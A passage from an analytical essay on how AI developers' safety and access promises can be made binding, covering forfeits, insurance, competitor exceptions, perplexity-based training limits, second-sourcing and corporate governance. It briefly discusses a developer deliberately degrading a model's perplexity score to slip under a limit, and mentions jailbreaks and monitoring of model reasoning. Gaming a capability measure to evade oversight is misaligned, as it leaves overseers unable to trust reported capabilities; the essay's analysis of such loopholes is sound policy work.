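If G is 100 and p is one in four, the forfeit must be at least 400. With a forfeit of 100, the developer would expect to pay only 25.

Damage to the developer's reputation counts towards the 400, so if proof of the breach would cost it 90 in lost trust, a forfeit of 310 is enough.

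Arbitrators also make mistakes. If a developer that keeps its promise still has a 5% chance of losing the forfeit, breaking the promise raises its risk by only 20 percentage points, from 5% to 25%. The forfeit must then be 500 to deter a breach, and an honest developer can expect to lose 25 despite keeping its promise. Vague terms are therefore harmful in two ways, because they make real breaches harder to prove and false accusations harder to refute.

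The redrafted clause sets the forfeit at a smaller multiple of the rent because it makes breaches easier to prove. Reserving 20,000 chips for a quarter provides about 43.8 million chip-hours. At a rent of $2 an hour, a developer that kept them all for itself would gain $87.6 million. If the auditor gives complainants an 80% chance of proving this, a forfeit of $109.5 million, or 1.25 times the rent, is just enough to offset the gain. With a 25% chance, the forfeit would need to be $350.4 million, or four times the rent. An honest developer should therefore want an auditor too, because an auditor lets it make a believable promise with much less money at risk.

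The rent may understate the gain, because in a boom a developer may earn far more from a chip than it would pay to rent one. The multiple would then have to rise with demand.

### Bonds, damages and insurance

A forfeit deters a developer only if someone can collect it. The developer may be insolvent by the time an arbitrator rules, or may delay payment with a long appeal. Money in escrow avoids this problem because the developer has already handed it over. But the developer can't use that money for anything else, so escrow is expensive even if the developer keeps its promise. If $110 million sits in an escrow account that pays 4% a year, and the developer could have earned 10% by investing it in its business, the escrow costs it $6.6 million a year. Quarterly audits reduce this cost because the account has to cover only a quarter or two at a time.

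The redrafted clause sends the forfeited money to a research fund, because a complainant who would receive it has a reason to provoke a breach. But if the developer values each dollar that goes to the fund at 20 cents, losing $100 costs it only $80, so it would need to put up 25% more to make the same promise believable.

Without a bond, the parties could write the forfeit into their contract as liquidated damages, a sum agreed in advance that a party must pay if it breaches. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), the sum must be reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving that loss. Courts treat an unreasonably large sum as a penalty and refuse to enforce it. English law has been more permissive since the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Cavendish Square v Makdessi*, which allows the sum to exceed the loss if it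 protects a legitimate interest and is not out of all proportion to that interest.

The forfeit needed to deter a breach depends on what the developer gains and how likely it is to get away with it, whereas American courts look mainly at what the other side loses. A research team that lost its chips could plausibly claim 1.25 times the market rent, since it would have to find replacements and would lose time. Four times the rent would look much more like a penalty, and courts may treat it as one even if the contract calls it a bond. Parties who want a contract that courts will enforce should therefore improve the chance of proving a breach before they raise the forfeit. Legislatures have more freedom when they set fines.

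Compulsory insurance against the harm that a safety promise is meant to prevent can give a developer a reason to invest in safety. Suppose an accident would do 1,000 of damage, but the developer has only 200 to lose. A safety programme that costs 10 would reduce the chance of the accident by two percentage points. That would save the developer only 4 on average, so it wouldn't run the programme. If the law made it buy insurance for the full 1,000, the programme would save the insurer 20 on average. The insurer could cut the premium by 15 in return for the programme, and both would gain.

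But the insurer has to know whether the programme is running. Otherwise the developer could take the discount and then neglect safety, knowing that the insurer would pay for an accident, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh moral hazard. Insurers can charge risky customers more, make them pay part of each loss, inspect their safety practices or refuse to cover them. But insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged customers to adopt superficial safety measures to avoid liability.

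In the article, Cristian Trout proposes a narrow legal requirement to insure against catastrophes. He would prefer a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by the few large developers it covers. A developer could not meet the requirement with a pure captive, which is an insurer it owns to insure itself. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a professional interest in the idea, though he says the company did not fund the research. He thinks such an insurer is unlikely to appear without government intervention, so a developer can't simply rely on one to back its promises today.

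A developer also should not be able to insure against the forfeit itself. If an insurer would pay the 400, breaking the promise would cost the developer only the premium.

### Who can let the developer off

A large forfeit can still fail if the people entitled to enforce it would rather have money. Suppose a developer owes an outside institute either chips or a forfeit of 400. Later, the chips are worth 100 to the developer and 60 to the institute. The developer offers the institute 80 to cancel the obligation, and each gains 20. A forfeit of 4,000 would not prevent this deal, because the developer would never have to pay it. If the institute's research with the chips would have been worth 200 to the public, the deal makes the public worse off without its consent. Schelling's house buyer faced the same problem, because the seller could pay the third party to cancel the bet.

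The parties can prevent this by giving someone else a right to enforce the promise. American law calls such a person a third-party beneficiary. According to the *Restatement*, the original parties can usually change the promise until the beneficiary has relied on it, sued over it or accepted it at their request. They can also agree at the start that they won't change it without the beneficiary's consent.

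If the contract had named the researchers who gave up other jobs because of the pledge, each of them could have objected to a change. OpenAI would then have had to satisfy about 25 people, some of whom cared more about the research than about money. A trustee with a duty to protect the research would be even harder to buy off, because taking money to approve a change would breach that duty. But this works only if the developer cannot replace the trustee with someone more agreeable.

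A trustee can also block sensible changes. Alignment researchers might find that they need fewer chips and more people to label data. The trustee could refuse the swap out of caution, or demand something in return. The clause could reduce this problem by letting the researchers swap chips for other research spending of equal cost. The developer should not have the same right, because it would be tempted to choose whichever spending helped its products most.

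### Rigid floors and flexible judgement

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies a person who wants to save but expects to be tempted to spend. She will learn later how much she needs to spend, and nobody else can verify it. Restricting her choices now protects her from temptation but may leave her unable to meet a real need. The best plan always includes a minimum level of saving, and the paper derives conditions under which that minimum is the only rule she needs.

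Similar reasoning applies to a minimum share of compute for safety. Suppose, with invented figures, that taking safety researchers' chips damages the developer's long-term plans by 10 in an ordinary month and benefits them by 30 in a real emergency. Managers who may take the chips whenever they claim an emergency will claim one every month. If one month in ten is a real emergency, this freedom damages the plans by an average of 6 a month, so the developer should bind itself. If three months in ten are real emergencies, the freedom benefits the plans by an average of 2 a month. Binding itself and keeping the freedom are equally good for the developer when a quarter of months are real emergencies.

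Emergencies that outsiders can verify, such as a power cut, don't require this choice, because the contract can excuse the developer while they last. The calculation covers only the developer's own plans, so if other people would bear part of the harm from neglected research, the right minimum is higher than the one the developer would choose.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, thinks the old policy was too rigid, though he speaks for himself and not for the company. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed the next danger threshold, the policy would have required the company to pause or slow down unilaterally. He thought this would badly hurt the company and do the public little good, so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company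 made unreasonable decisions.

Karnofsky also compares two of the policy's targets. The ASL-3 target led many teams to cooperate on defences against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Staff knew that their leaders supported the goal, and they could reach it. The next security target produced less urgency because nobody could see how to meet it. It seemed to require protection from state-backed hackers within about two years, which he considered impossible without a long pause. He concludes that the best targets are ambitious but achievable, and that the prospect of embarrassment and poor performance reviews is a strong enough reason to meet them.

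The critics worry that a company free to revise its targets will do so when they become expensive. The reviewers who accused leading developers of moving the goalposts had seen this happen several times. Karnofsky accepts that vague policies leave people more room to rationalize the convenient answer. He also doubts that any leading developer would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. If he is right, the old pledge misled people who expected a pause, and it was better to admit this before a pause was required.

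His evidence supports a different remedy just as well, which is to have an outsider decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. The deterrence condition assumes a fixed chance of proving a breach, but a company that judges its own models can reduce that chance, and a larger penalty gives it more reason to. An outside evaluator would not lose revenue by reporting that a model had crossed the threshold. Outside evaluation would not make an impossible target achievable, however, and outsiders would also struggle with ambiguous tests. A rigid promise is therefore easier to write about compute, which leaves records, than about dangerous capabilities, which require judgement.

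### Exceptions for competitors

Karnofsky objected mainly to a developer slowing down alone. Developers have long included exceptions for this case in their safety policies. METR, which developed the idea of such policies with him in 2023, advised developers to include an exception but to set demanding conditions for using it. The conditions are less demanding in Anthropic's later exceptions and in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

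| Policy | When the exception applies | What the developer may do | What it must do in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's advice, 2023 | Rivals' progress creates unacceptable risk, and the developer has tried everything else | Keep building stronger models | Tell staff, its board and governments that its own work is no longer safe |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
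| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Adjust its own safeguards | Announce the change, judge that it adds no meaningful risk and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic lacks a significant lead | Continue instead of pausing | Compare its risks and safeguards with rivals' in a Risk Report, and describe its efforts to get regulation |

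OpenAI's exception is the narrowest of the company policies, because it depends on a rival's release, which is public, and requires OpenAI to remain safer than that rival. But OpenAI decides whether it has met the conditions, and the level of safeguards it must keep falls as the rival's does. On a hypothetical scale from 0 to 10, if a careless rival's safeguards rate 2, OpenAI could lower its own from 8 to 3 and still be the more protective company.

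The exceptions of 2024 and 2025 depend on what a rival has done, while Anthropic's 2026 exception depends on how close the rival is. If every developer had only an exception like OpenAI's, none could use it until one of them acted differently from the rest. Under the 2026 exception, two careful and evenly matched developers could both decline to pause, each because the other was close. OpenAI's exception may not last either, since the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

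A developer can also make its promise take effect only once rivals match it. This removes the risk of going first, but the promise may never take effect. If four rivals must join and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all four join is only 66%. If the promise also lapses whenever any one of them leaves, it can last only as long as the least reliable rival stays. Requiring only three of the four would make the arrangement more likely to start and to last, but the developer would have to tolerate one competitor that doesn't slow down.

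Somebody must also verify that other developers have complied. According to Marketplace's *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?*, Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI suggested in 2023 that developers could hire the same auditor and agree in their contracts with it to pause if their models failed specified tests. The auditor would know when a model had failed, and the contracts could oblige the other developers to pause too. Schuett saw this as an intermediate step and thought governments would probably have to enforce pauses in the end.

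Competition law is another obstacle. Lawyers have warned that American courts might treat coordination between leading developers as an illegal restriction of output, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Amodei wants the government to consider an exemption for safety work, while OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, thinks none is needed. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, fears that the leading developers would use shared rules to protect their position. Contracts with a common auditor might not remove the legal risk, because courts have sometimes treated parallel contracts with one intermediary as an agreement among rivals.

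### Pachocki's shared limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a promise of this kind on November 22, 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested that developers agree on limits that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limits would rest partly on *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Models read text in pieces called tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that a model gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

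log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)/N.

A lower score means better predictions. OpenAI's scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. Its models began regularly solving hard mathematical problems at around 0.76, according to Qubit's *Az OpenAI közös felső határt szabna a mesterséges intelligencia fejlettségének* (2026). Pachocki expects further major capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He also warns that from 2027 AI may speed up its own development faster than monitoring can improve.

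A shared score is useful because it lets developers set a limit before they know which dangerous abilities will appear. But the scores depend on how each company divides text into tokens. Suppose two equally good models give a passage the same total log-probability, −120. If one company divides the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 160, the first model scores 1.0 and the second scores 0.75, which seems much closer to the limit. David Manheim pointed out that a naive comparison would put Anthropic at this disadvantage because its models use more tokens per word (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, 2026). Several OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is not hard and that the company had not made a specific proposal. Dividing by the number of characters instead would correct this example, though companies would still have to agree on which text to use.

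Pachocki argues that perplexity is harder to manipulate than ordinary tests, which companies can train a model specifically to pass. That is a good reason to use perplexity when a company wants its model to look better than it is, but a company under a limit would want its model to look worse. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Manheim, thought that a developer could easily worsen its score while barely reducing the capabilities it cared about. Manheim considered perplexity harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agreed that deliberate sabotage would be simple.

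A developer could also comply honestly and still build a more dangerous model. Pachocki acknowledges that teaching a model to reason step by step makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity (Infobae, *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes*, 2026). This is probably why he wants other measurements alongside perplexity. A limit on only the first stage of training would encourage developers to put more effort into the later stages.

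Most of the terms that OpenAI's 2023 pledge lacked are missing here too. Pachocki did not name a first limit or a starting date. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors of models' step-by-step reasoning, but he did not say how well it would have to work. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's published scores come from internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported the idea eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that shared standards would keep cautious developers from falling behind, but did not say who would enforce the limits.

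Pachocki made a proposal, so leaving these terms open does not break a promise. OpenAI also gave something up by publishing scores that help its competitors. It could go further without waiting for them by naming a limit it would observe if a stated number of rivals did the same.

Stein-Perlman would rather limit the compute that developers use. An auditor could check compliance using the same chip records that the redrafted 20% clause relies on, and no developer could meet the cap by making its model look worse. But as algorithms improve, developers can build more capable models with the same chips, so the cap would have to fall over time. A contract would need to fix the schedule of reductions in advance or name someone other than the developers to set it.

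## How can a promise of future access be written so that it binds?

A contract can fix a schedule of compute limits years in advance, but it can't describe a model that nobody has built yet. Businesses that adapt their work to a developer's models will also want later versions, at prices that neither side can predict. In the 1980s, economists interested in the chip industry showed that a seller can reassure such customers by licensing a competitor to sell the future product. This practice, called second-sourcing, doesn't require the seller to describe the product in advance.

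### Inviting a competitor

*Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) considers a monopolist whose customers must pay setup costs before they can use a new product. The monopolist cannot guarantee low prices afterwards, because customers will already have paid those costs.

Suppose a customer would gain 100 a year from an AI model for two years, and serving the customer would cost the developer 20 a year (the figures are invented). The customer must first spend 120 adapting its software. Together they could gain 40 (200 of benefit, minus 40 for serving the customer and 120 for adapting the software). But in the second year the developer can charge the full 100, which leaves the customer with no gain that year. Since the customer would lose 20 in the first year even if the model were free, it never adapts its software.

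The developer could pay customers 20 to sign up, but some people would take the money and never use the model. Licensing a rival to sell the same model from the second year works better. Competition brings the second-year price down to about 20, so the customer gains 80 that year and is willing to pay up to 60 for the first. The developer earns 40 instead of nothing, even though it gives up all its second-year profit.

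If adapting the software cost only 50, the developer wouldn't need a rival. It could charge 50 in the first year and 100 in the second, and would earn 110 with or without competition. Farrell and Gallini similarly find that committing to later competition can raise a monopolist's profits when setup costs are large, but that a price commitment typically adds nothing when they are small.

A second seller also protects customers from a decline in quality, which is harder to specify in a contract than price. A developer could keep its price and let responses slow down, or quietly serve a cheaper, compressed copy of the model. Shepard's *Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies* (1987) showed that licensing competitors makes a promise of quality believable, because customers can leave a supplier whose quality slips. The extra demand this attracts may make licensing profitable even if two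 suppliers have higher costs than one.

The licence has to fix the rival's royalty in advance. If the developer could later charge the rival 60 per customer, the rival's cost of serving each customer would rise from 20 to 80, and the customer would lose most of its protection.

### How IBM's chips got a second source

Computer makers wanted second sources, other companies that made the same chip, long before economists explained why sellers might agree to them. In the Computer History Museum's *Intel 386 Microprocessor Sole Source Decision Oral History Panel* (2008), former Intel executives recalled that early chips were unreliable and often scarce. Jack Carsten, who had run Intel's components group, said that sellers tried to sign up companies that would announce a chip as second sources, and then made sure those companies never shipped it.

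Soon after Intel introduced its 8086 processor in 1978, other companies had agreed to make it too, but most of these second sources were not producing it. Mostek dropped the chip to make a rival one from Motorola, and neither Siemens nor Fujitsu could manufacture it even with Intel's help. IBM, which used a version of the chip in its first personal computer, wanted an American second source that could deliver.

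The executives disagreed about when IBM insisted on a second source. Carsten said IBM's purchasing department would not let the computer go into production without one, and had a competing design based on Motorola's chip. Dave House, another executive, remembered that a team outside the department's control had already designed the computer, and that the pressure came after it sold well. The dates fit House's account better, because IBM launched the computer in August 1981 and Intel signed its contract with AMD in February 1982.

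If House is right, IBM made itself dependent on Intel before it had any protection, and got a second source because Intel wanted IBM's future orders. This differs slightly from the bargain in Farrell and Gallini's model. But many other computer makers had not yet chosen a processor. Tom Dunlap, later Intel's general counsel, said the company expected a second source to persuade more of them to choose Intel's, leaving Intel with a smaller share of a much bigger market.

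In 1983 IBM also won the right to make Intel's processors itself, though only for its own computers. In return, it agreed to buy from Intel a certain share of the processors it needed, as long as Intel could deliver them.

AMD needed a promise too, because it was giving up a partnership with another chipmaker, Zilog. It wanted to be sure it could make later generations of the 8086. The contract let each company earn rights to the other's products by offering products of equal complexity, but neither had to accept what the other offered.

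By mid-1984 Intel wanted to be the only maker of its next major processor, the 386. AMD could earn the right to make the 386 only if Intel accepted AMD's products, and Intel secretly decided to accept no more of them, as Werdegar (1994) recounted for the California Supreme Court in *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. v. Intel Corp*. Intel kept talking to AMD so that AMD would not turn to another chipmaker. A manager wrote that Intel didn't need a second source, "especially since everyone assumes AMD will be one". For about two years, Intel benefited from its commitment to a second source without facing competition from one.

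Intel could risk this partly because customers needed AMD less. According to the Computer History Museum's summary of the panel, chips had become more reliable, Intel made them in duplicate factories, and the success of IBM's computer had created demand for the 386.

AMD went to arbitration in 1987, and the hearings took 355 days over four and a half years. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that, after an early ruling, AMD said it would ask for $500 million and the rights to the 386. The arbitrator found that Intel had acted in bad faith but refused to award lost profits on the 386, because AMD had waited too long to seek arbitration or copy the chip. For the 386 breach, he gave AMD one dollar and a free licence to any Intel technology in AMD's version of the chip. He also awarded over $10 million for breaches involving other products.

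AMD released its version of the 386 in March 1991, more than five years after Intel's. The Supreme Court upheld the licence in December 1994 by four votes to three.

AMD's rights to existing chips had worked well enough. It needed Intel's consent to make future ones, and Intel withheld that consent as soon as a chip was valuable enough to keep to itself. A stronger contract would have given AMD the right to make each successor from a fixed date at a fixed royalty. But Intel might then have spent less on developing the 386, since it would have had to share the proceeds.

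### What a second source means for AI

| Arrangement | What it protects against | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | The developer retiring the model, raising its price or going out of business | Later versions, which the developer may keep closed |
| One model sold through several clouds | A price rise, breakdown or refusal at one cloud | The developer's decision to retire the model or raise its price everywhere |
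| Software that runs on several kinds of chip | One chipmaker's prices and delays | General shortages, minimum payments already owed, and the work of adapting to new chips |

Open weights come closest to what the economists had in mind, because many companies can host the same model and compete for customers. A host might serve a compressed copy to save money, but customers can compare its answers with those of the published original. Open weights don't secure access to future versions, which a developer can keep closed, as Meta did with Muse Spark even though businesses relied on its earlier models.

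Selling a model through several clouds gives customers much less protection than it seems to. Amazon and Google both sell Claude, but neither could continue if Anthropic ended its licence. Microsoft has a stronger position with OpenAI, which agreed in October 2025 to extend Microsoft's rights to its models through 2032, including models not yet built. AMD wanted the same kind of right to Intel's future products. The agreement protects Microsoft directly, but it protects Microsoft's customers only while Microsoft chooses to offer those models.

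A large buyer can create second sources itself by dividing its orders. In April 2026 the European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026) announced four contracts, together worth up to €180 million over six years, so that EU institutions would not depend on a single cloud provider. A small business can rarely do this, because it would have to learn and test several systems.

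### The terms of an access clause

A customer with only one supplier has to rely on its contract. If a hospital needs 90 days to test a replacement for the model that summarises its patients' records, its contract should require the supplier to give at least 90 days' notice before withdrawing the model. The notice period should not start until a replacement is available for testing.

The contract also needs a price formula. Developers usually charge by the token, so if an updated model divides the same text into 30% more tokens, the hospital's bill rises by 30% even though the price per token hasn't changed. Charging per thousand words of patient records would avoid this. The hospital might also ask never to pay more than new customers do, in case the market price falls.

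Both protections end when the contract does, which is when the hospital is most dependent on the model. An option to renew at the formula price would prevent hold-up then. The developer would charge for the option, because it would have to honour the price even if its computing costs had risen.

A right to use a model is worth little if the developer has no spare chips, as Windsurf found when it offered to pay for all the capacity it needed and didn't get it. The hospital could reserve a certain number of requests per minute with a maximum response time. The contract should also state how the developer will divide its capacity in a shortage, for example in proportion to what each customer reserved. In return, the developer will probably want a take-or-pay commitment, which would require the hospital to pay for the reserved capacity even if it doesn't use it.

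These terms don't help if the developer closes down. Lenders to large construction projects often have *step-in rights*, which let them take over a project if the company running it fails. A cloud company that already hosts a model could have a similar right to keep serving the model to existing customers for a year. It could do this more easily than the hospital, which has neither the chips nor the staff.

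With *escrow*, the developer deposits the model's weights and the software needed to run them with a third party, which releases them if specified events occur. A bankruptcy filing or ten days without service would be easy to verify, but the parties could argue for months about whether the developer had stopped providing "adequate support". The third party should also regularly load and run the model, because one missing file could make the deposit useless.

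American bankruptcy law lets a licensee keep using technology after its owner goes bankrupt, but only as the technology existed when the case began. Escrow doesn't provide future versions either, and putting a powerful model's weights in escrow creates another copy that thieves could target.

### Microsoft's promises to Europe

Microsoft combined several of these terms in April 2025, when Europeans feared that a political dispute might cut them off from American cloud services. It promised to "promptly and vigorously contest" any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, and to go to court if necessary. It also promised that if it lost, European partners would keep services running, with a legal right to use back-up copies of its code stored in Switzerland.

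A year later, Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel (2026), in *One year on*, reviewed the company's progress. Both are Microsoft executives.

| Promise | What Microsoft has since reported | What remains uncertain or uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Contest any suspension order | The duty is in contracts with national governments and the European Commission | Microsoft must fight the order but need not win |
| Fallback through European partners | It has launched a partnership with Delos Cloud, a German provider | The fallback applies only if a non-European government's restrictions make Microsoft stop |
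| Back-up code in Switzerland | The 2026 review does not mention it | Which code Microsoft will store, and how often it will update it |
| European board for its data centres | The board took office in June 2025 | Its members work for a Microsoft subsidiary |

Only the duty to contest an order is clearly part of customers' contracts. According to a 2025 Microsoft overview, the clause is in government customers' data protection terms. The announcement did not extend it to private companies, so a manufacturer in Bavaria can't assume it has the same right as the German government.

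Even a government would have little to claim if Microsoft fought an order to suspend service, lost and then obeyed it. Microsoft promises compensation if it hands over European customers' data in violation of EU law, but it announced no payment for a suspended service. Such a payment would at least have helped governments to move elsewhere.

The Swiss repository is a form of escrow, but The Stack noted that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had not specified what code he meant. To keep a ministry's email running, a partner would need suitable data centres, the ministry's data and people who understood the system, as well as the code. Delos could provide some of this, since it is building a cloud on Microsoft's technology with German staff, but it would have to absorb many new customers in a crisis. According to Microsoft's overview, the fallback is for public bodies and highly regulated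 customers.

Microsoft also sells systems that let customers run AI models on their own machines, even with no outside connection. These protect a customer from a sudden cut-off better than a lawsuit would. None of these arrangements would stop Microsoft from raising its prices or retiring a service for commercial reasons.

### Patents, chip designs and video games

Courts have made companies honour vaguer promises of access than Microsoft's. Bodies that set technical standards, such as the one for Wi-Fi, usually ask members to promise "reasonable and non-discriminatory" licences for any of their patents that the standard requires. Manufacturers then build the standard into their products and can't easily remove it.

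Motorola made this promise about patents on Wi-Fi and video compression. In October 2010 it asked Microsoft for 2.25% of the price of each product that used the patents, including the Xbox games console. On a $200 console, that would be $4.50 for the Wi-Fi patents alone. Microsoft sued, arguing that Motorola had broken a contract with the standards bodies that was meant to benefit companies like Microsoft.

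The courts agreed that Microsoft could enforce the promise. In 2013 a federal judge in Seattle set a reasonable royalty. For the Wi-Fi patents it was 3.471 cents per Xbox, less than a hundredth of what Motorola had asked for. A jury then awarded Microsoft $14.5 million, mostly for the cost of moving a warehouse out of Germany, where Motorola had sought to block its sales. An appeals court upheld the result in 2015.

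A promise can bind even if it leaves out the price, provided that the people relying on it can sue and a court is willing to calculate a fair price. An AI developer could make such a promise to an industry body for the benefit of everyone who builds on its models. But a patent holder can keep its promise just by not suing, whereas a developer has to run a service every day. A judge can set a royalty once but would find it much harder to supervise response times and the handling of chip shortages for years.

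Competition authorities face this difficulty when merging companies promise to keep serving their rivals. In 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's competitors license, and said it would keep Arm's licensing open. Britain's competition authority thought promises about future conduct would not solve the problem. Nvidia could have honoured every licence and still given its own engineers earlier information or better support. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to block the purchase in December 2021, and Nvidia gave up two months later, so the promise was never put into practice. Nvidia's later promise to keep Hugging Face open raises much the same concern.

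Microsoft had more success when it bought the games publisher Activision Blizzard for $68.7 billion. It offered rivals ten-year agreements, and in May 2023 the European Commission accepted a ten-year commitment that covered existing and future games. People in Europe who owned an Activision game could play it through any streaming service, and the services would pay Microsoft no licence fee. An independent trustee would monitor compliance.

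Britain had rejected a similar offer a month earlier, partly because it would have required years of supervision in a fast-changing market. It approved the deal only after Microsoft agreed to transfer the streaming rights outside Europe to another publisher, Ubisoft. The transfer covered every Activision game for PCs and consoles released over the next 15 years, so Ubisoft became a second source with a right to future releases. Regulators no longer had to judge whether Microsoft treated each streaming service fairly, because Microsoft no longer controlled those rights.

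Activision's best-known series, Call of Duty, has continued to appear on Sony's PlayStation. This doesn't prove that the agreements worked, because Microsoft also earns a lot of money from PlayStation owners. Microsoft's earlier purchase of another publisher, ZeniMax, shows why a regulator might want more than reassurance. The FTC accused Microsoft of telling European officials that it had no incentive to withhold ZeniMax's games from rival consoles, and then making some of them exclusive. The European Commission replied that it had not relied on those statements and had approved the purchase without conditions, which means Microsoft had no commitment to break.

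### When the developer needs to withdraw a model

A games publisher seldom has a safety reason to withdraw its product, but an AI developer may discover after release that a model can help people make weapons. A guarantee of access could then discourage the developer from withdrawing the model.

Suppose that keeping a dangerous model available would cost the developer 50 on average in accidents and lawsuits, while withdrawing it would cost 30 in lost revenue (these figures are invented too). The developer would withdraw it. But if it also owed customers 40 for breaking its guarantee, withdrawal would cost 70, and it would keep the model available even though the harm to the public could be far greater than 50.

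Second sources make withdrawal even harder. They protect customers because the developer can't stop them from selling the model, but the developer needs to be able to stop sales if the model is dangerous. A licence to a second source therefore needs a recall clause that binds both companies, though open weights can't be recalled.

The portable records that Xie studied would avoid part of the conflict, because a platform that offers them can still remove a failing agent. A developer could likewise promise customers their data, test results and settings in a form that other models can use, while keeping the right to withdraw its own model. That promise wouldn't help a customer who needs work that only the withdrawn model can do.

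A contract that does guarantee access should contain an exception for safety, along these lines:

1. The developer may suspend a model if a test or incident gives it good reason to believe that continued use could contribute to mass casualties, a major cyberattack or a loss of human control.
2. It must use the narrowest measure that would work, such as blocking one kind of request.
3. A suspension applies equally to all customers and to the developer's own products. The developer may continue using the model only to study or fix the danger.
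4. Within three days, the developer must give its evidence to an evaluator named in the contract. The suspension stands while the evaluator considers it.
5. The suspension ends after 30 days unless the evaluator agrees that the danger remains.
6. Customers receive a refund, the closest safe substitute at the same price, and a fixed sum towards the cost of switching.
7. If the evaluator finds that the developer had no good reason, the developer owes full damages.
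8. No escrow agent or second source may release or run the model during a suspension.

The fixed sum in term 6 discourages false alarms. If there were no danger but the developer would gain 12 by moving the model's chips to a newer product, a payment of more than 12 would remove the temptation to raise a false alarm. In the earlier example, though, a payment of more than 20 would lead the developer to keep a dangerous model running, so the sum should be between 12 and 20. If the developer stood to gain 25 from a false alarm, no sum could prevent both problems, and the contract would have to rely on the evaluator.

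A developer could still abuse the exception. Almost any capable model will do something alarming if testers try hard enough, so a developer that wanted to retire an expensive model could keep ordering tests until the model failed one. The evaluator should therefore assess whether the model is more dangerous than others the developer still sells.

The developer could also use the exception against a single competitor. Term 3 prevents it from suspending only Cursor or Windsurf, but under term 2 it could block a kind of request that one customer's business depends on. If the developer blocked all questions about hacking, a company that uses the model to look for flaws in its clients' software would be ruined, while most other customers would hardly notice. The block might instead be a sensible response to a real danger, and the evaluator would have to decide whether it was before the company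 ran out of money.

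## Can a company's charter and ownership hold it to its promises?

A contract can name an outside evaluator to judge whether a developer had good reason to withdraw a model, but the developer's own directors and managers make most decisions, including when to release a model and how much to spend on testing. A company can make its promises more believable by giving some of these decisions to people who wouldn't profit if the company broke them.

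Suppose a release would break a safety promise but make the company money. A founder with 10% of the shares would gain a tenth of that money, while a trustee with no shares would gain nothing and so has less reason to allow the release. But she can protect the promise only if she hears about the release in time, she has the power to stop it, and the founder can't remove her.

### What a public benefit corporation owes the public

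Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's stated public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term good of humanity.

The law doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get. Directors satisfy the duty if they inform themselves, have no personal conflict of interest and make a decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. One board might delay a risky model for a year, while another might release it because a rival would soon sell something similar. Both could probably defend their decisions in court, so the law protects directors whether they keep an expensive promise or break it for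 reasons they can explain.

Only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, even if the company's stated purpose is to benefit the public. In a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, about 24,100 shares would be enough, so many investment funds could sue, but those funds would usually profit from the release. The company must report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but the law doesn't require it to publish the report or have an outsider check it.

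Public benefit status makes more difference when someone wants to buy the company. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Elon Musk's offer for Twitter. The price was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern against the money.

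The status isn't permanent either. Since 2020, Delaware has let directors and a simple majority of the voting shares remove it, unless the company's charter requires more.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has added its own arrangements to the Delaware rules. It had five classes of shares when it listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
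| A | The public, founders and staff | One per share, together 49.9% on most matters | Yes |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters | No |
| N | Partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

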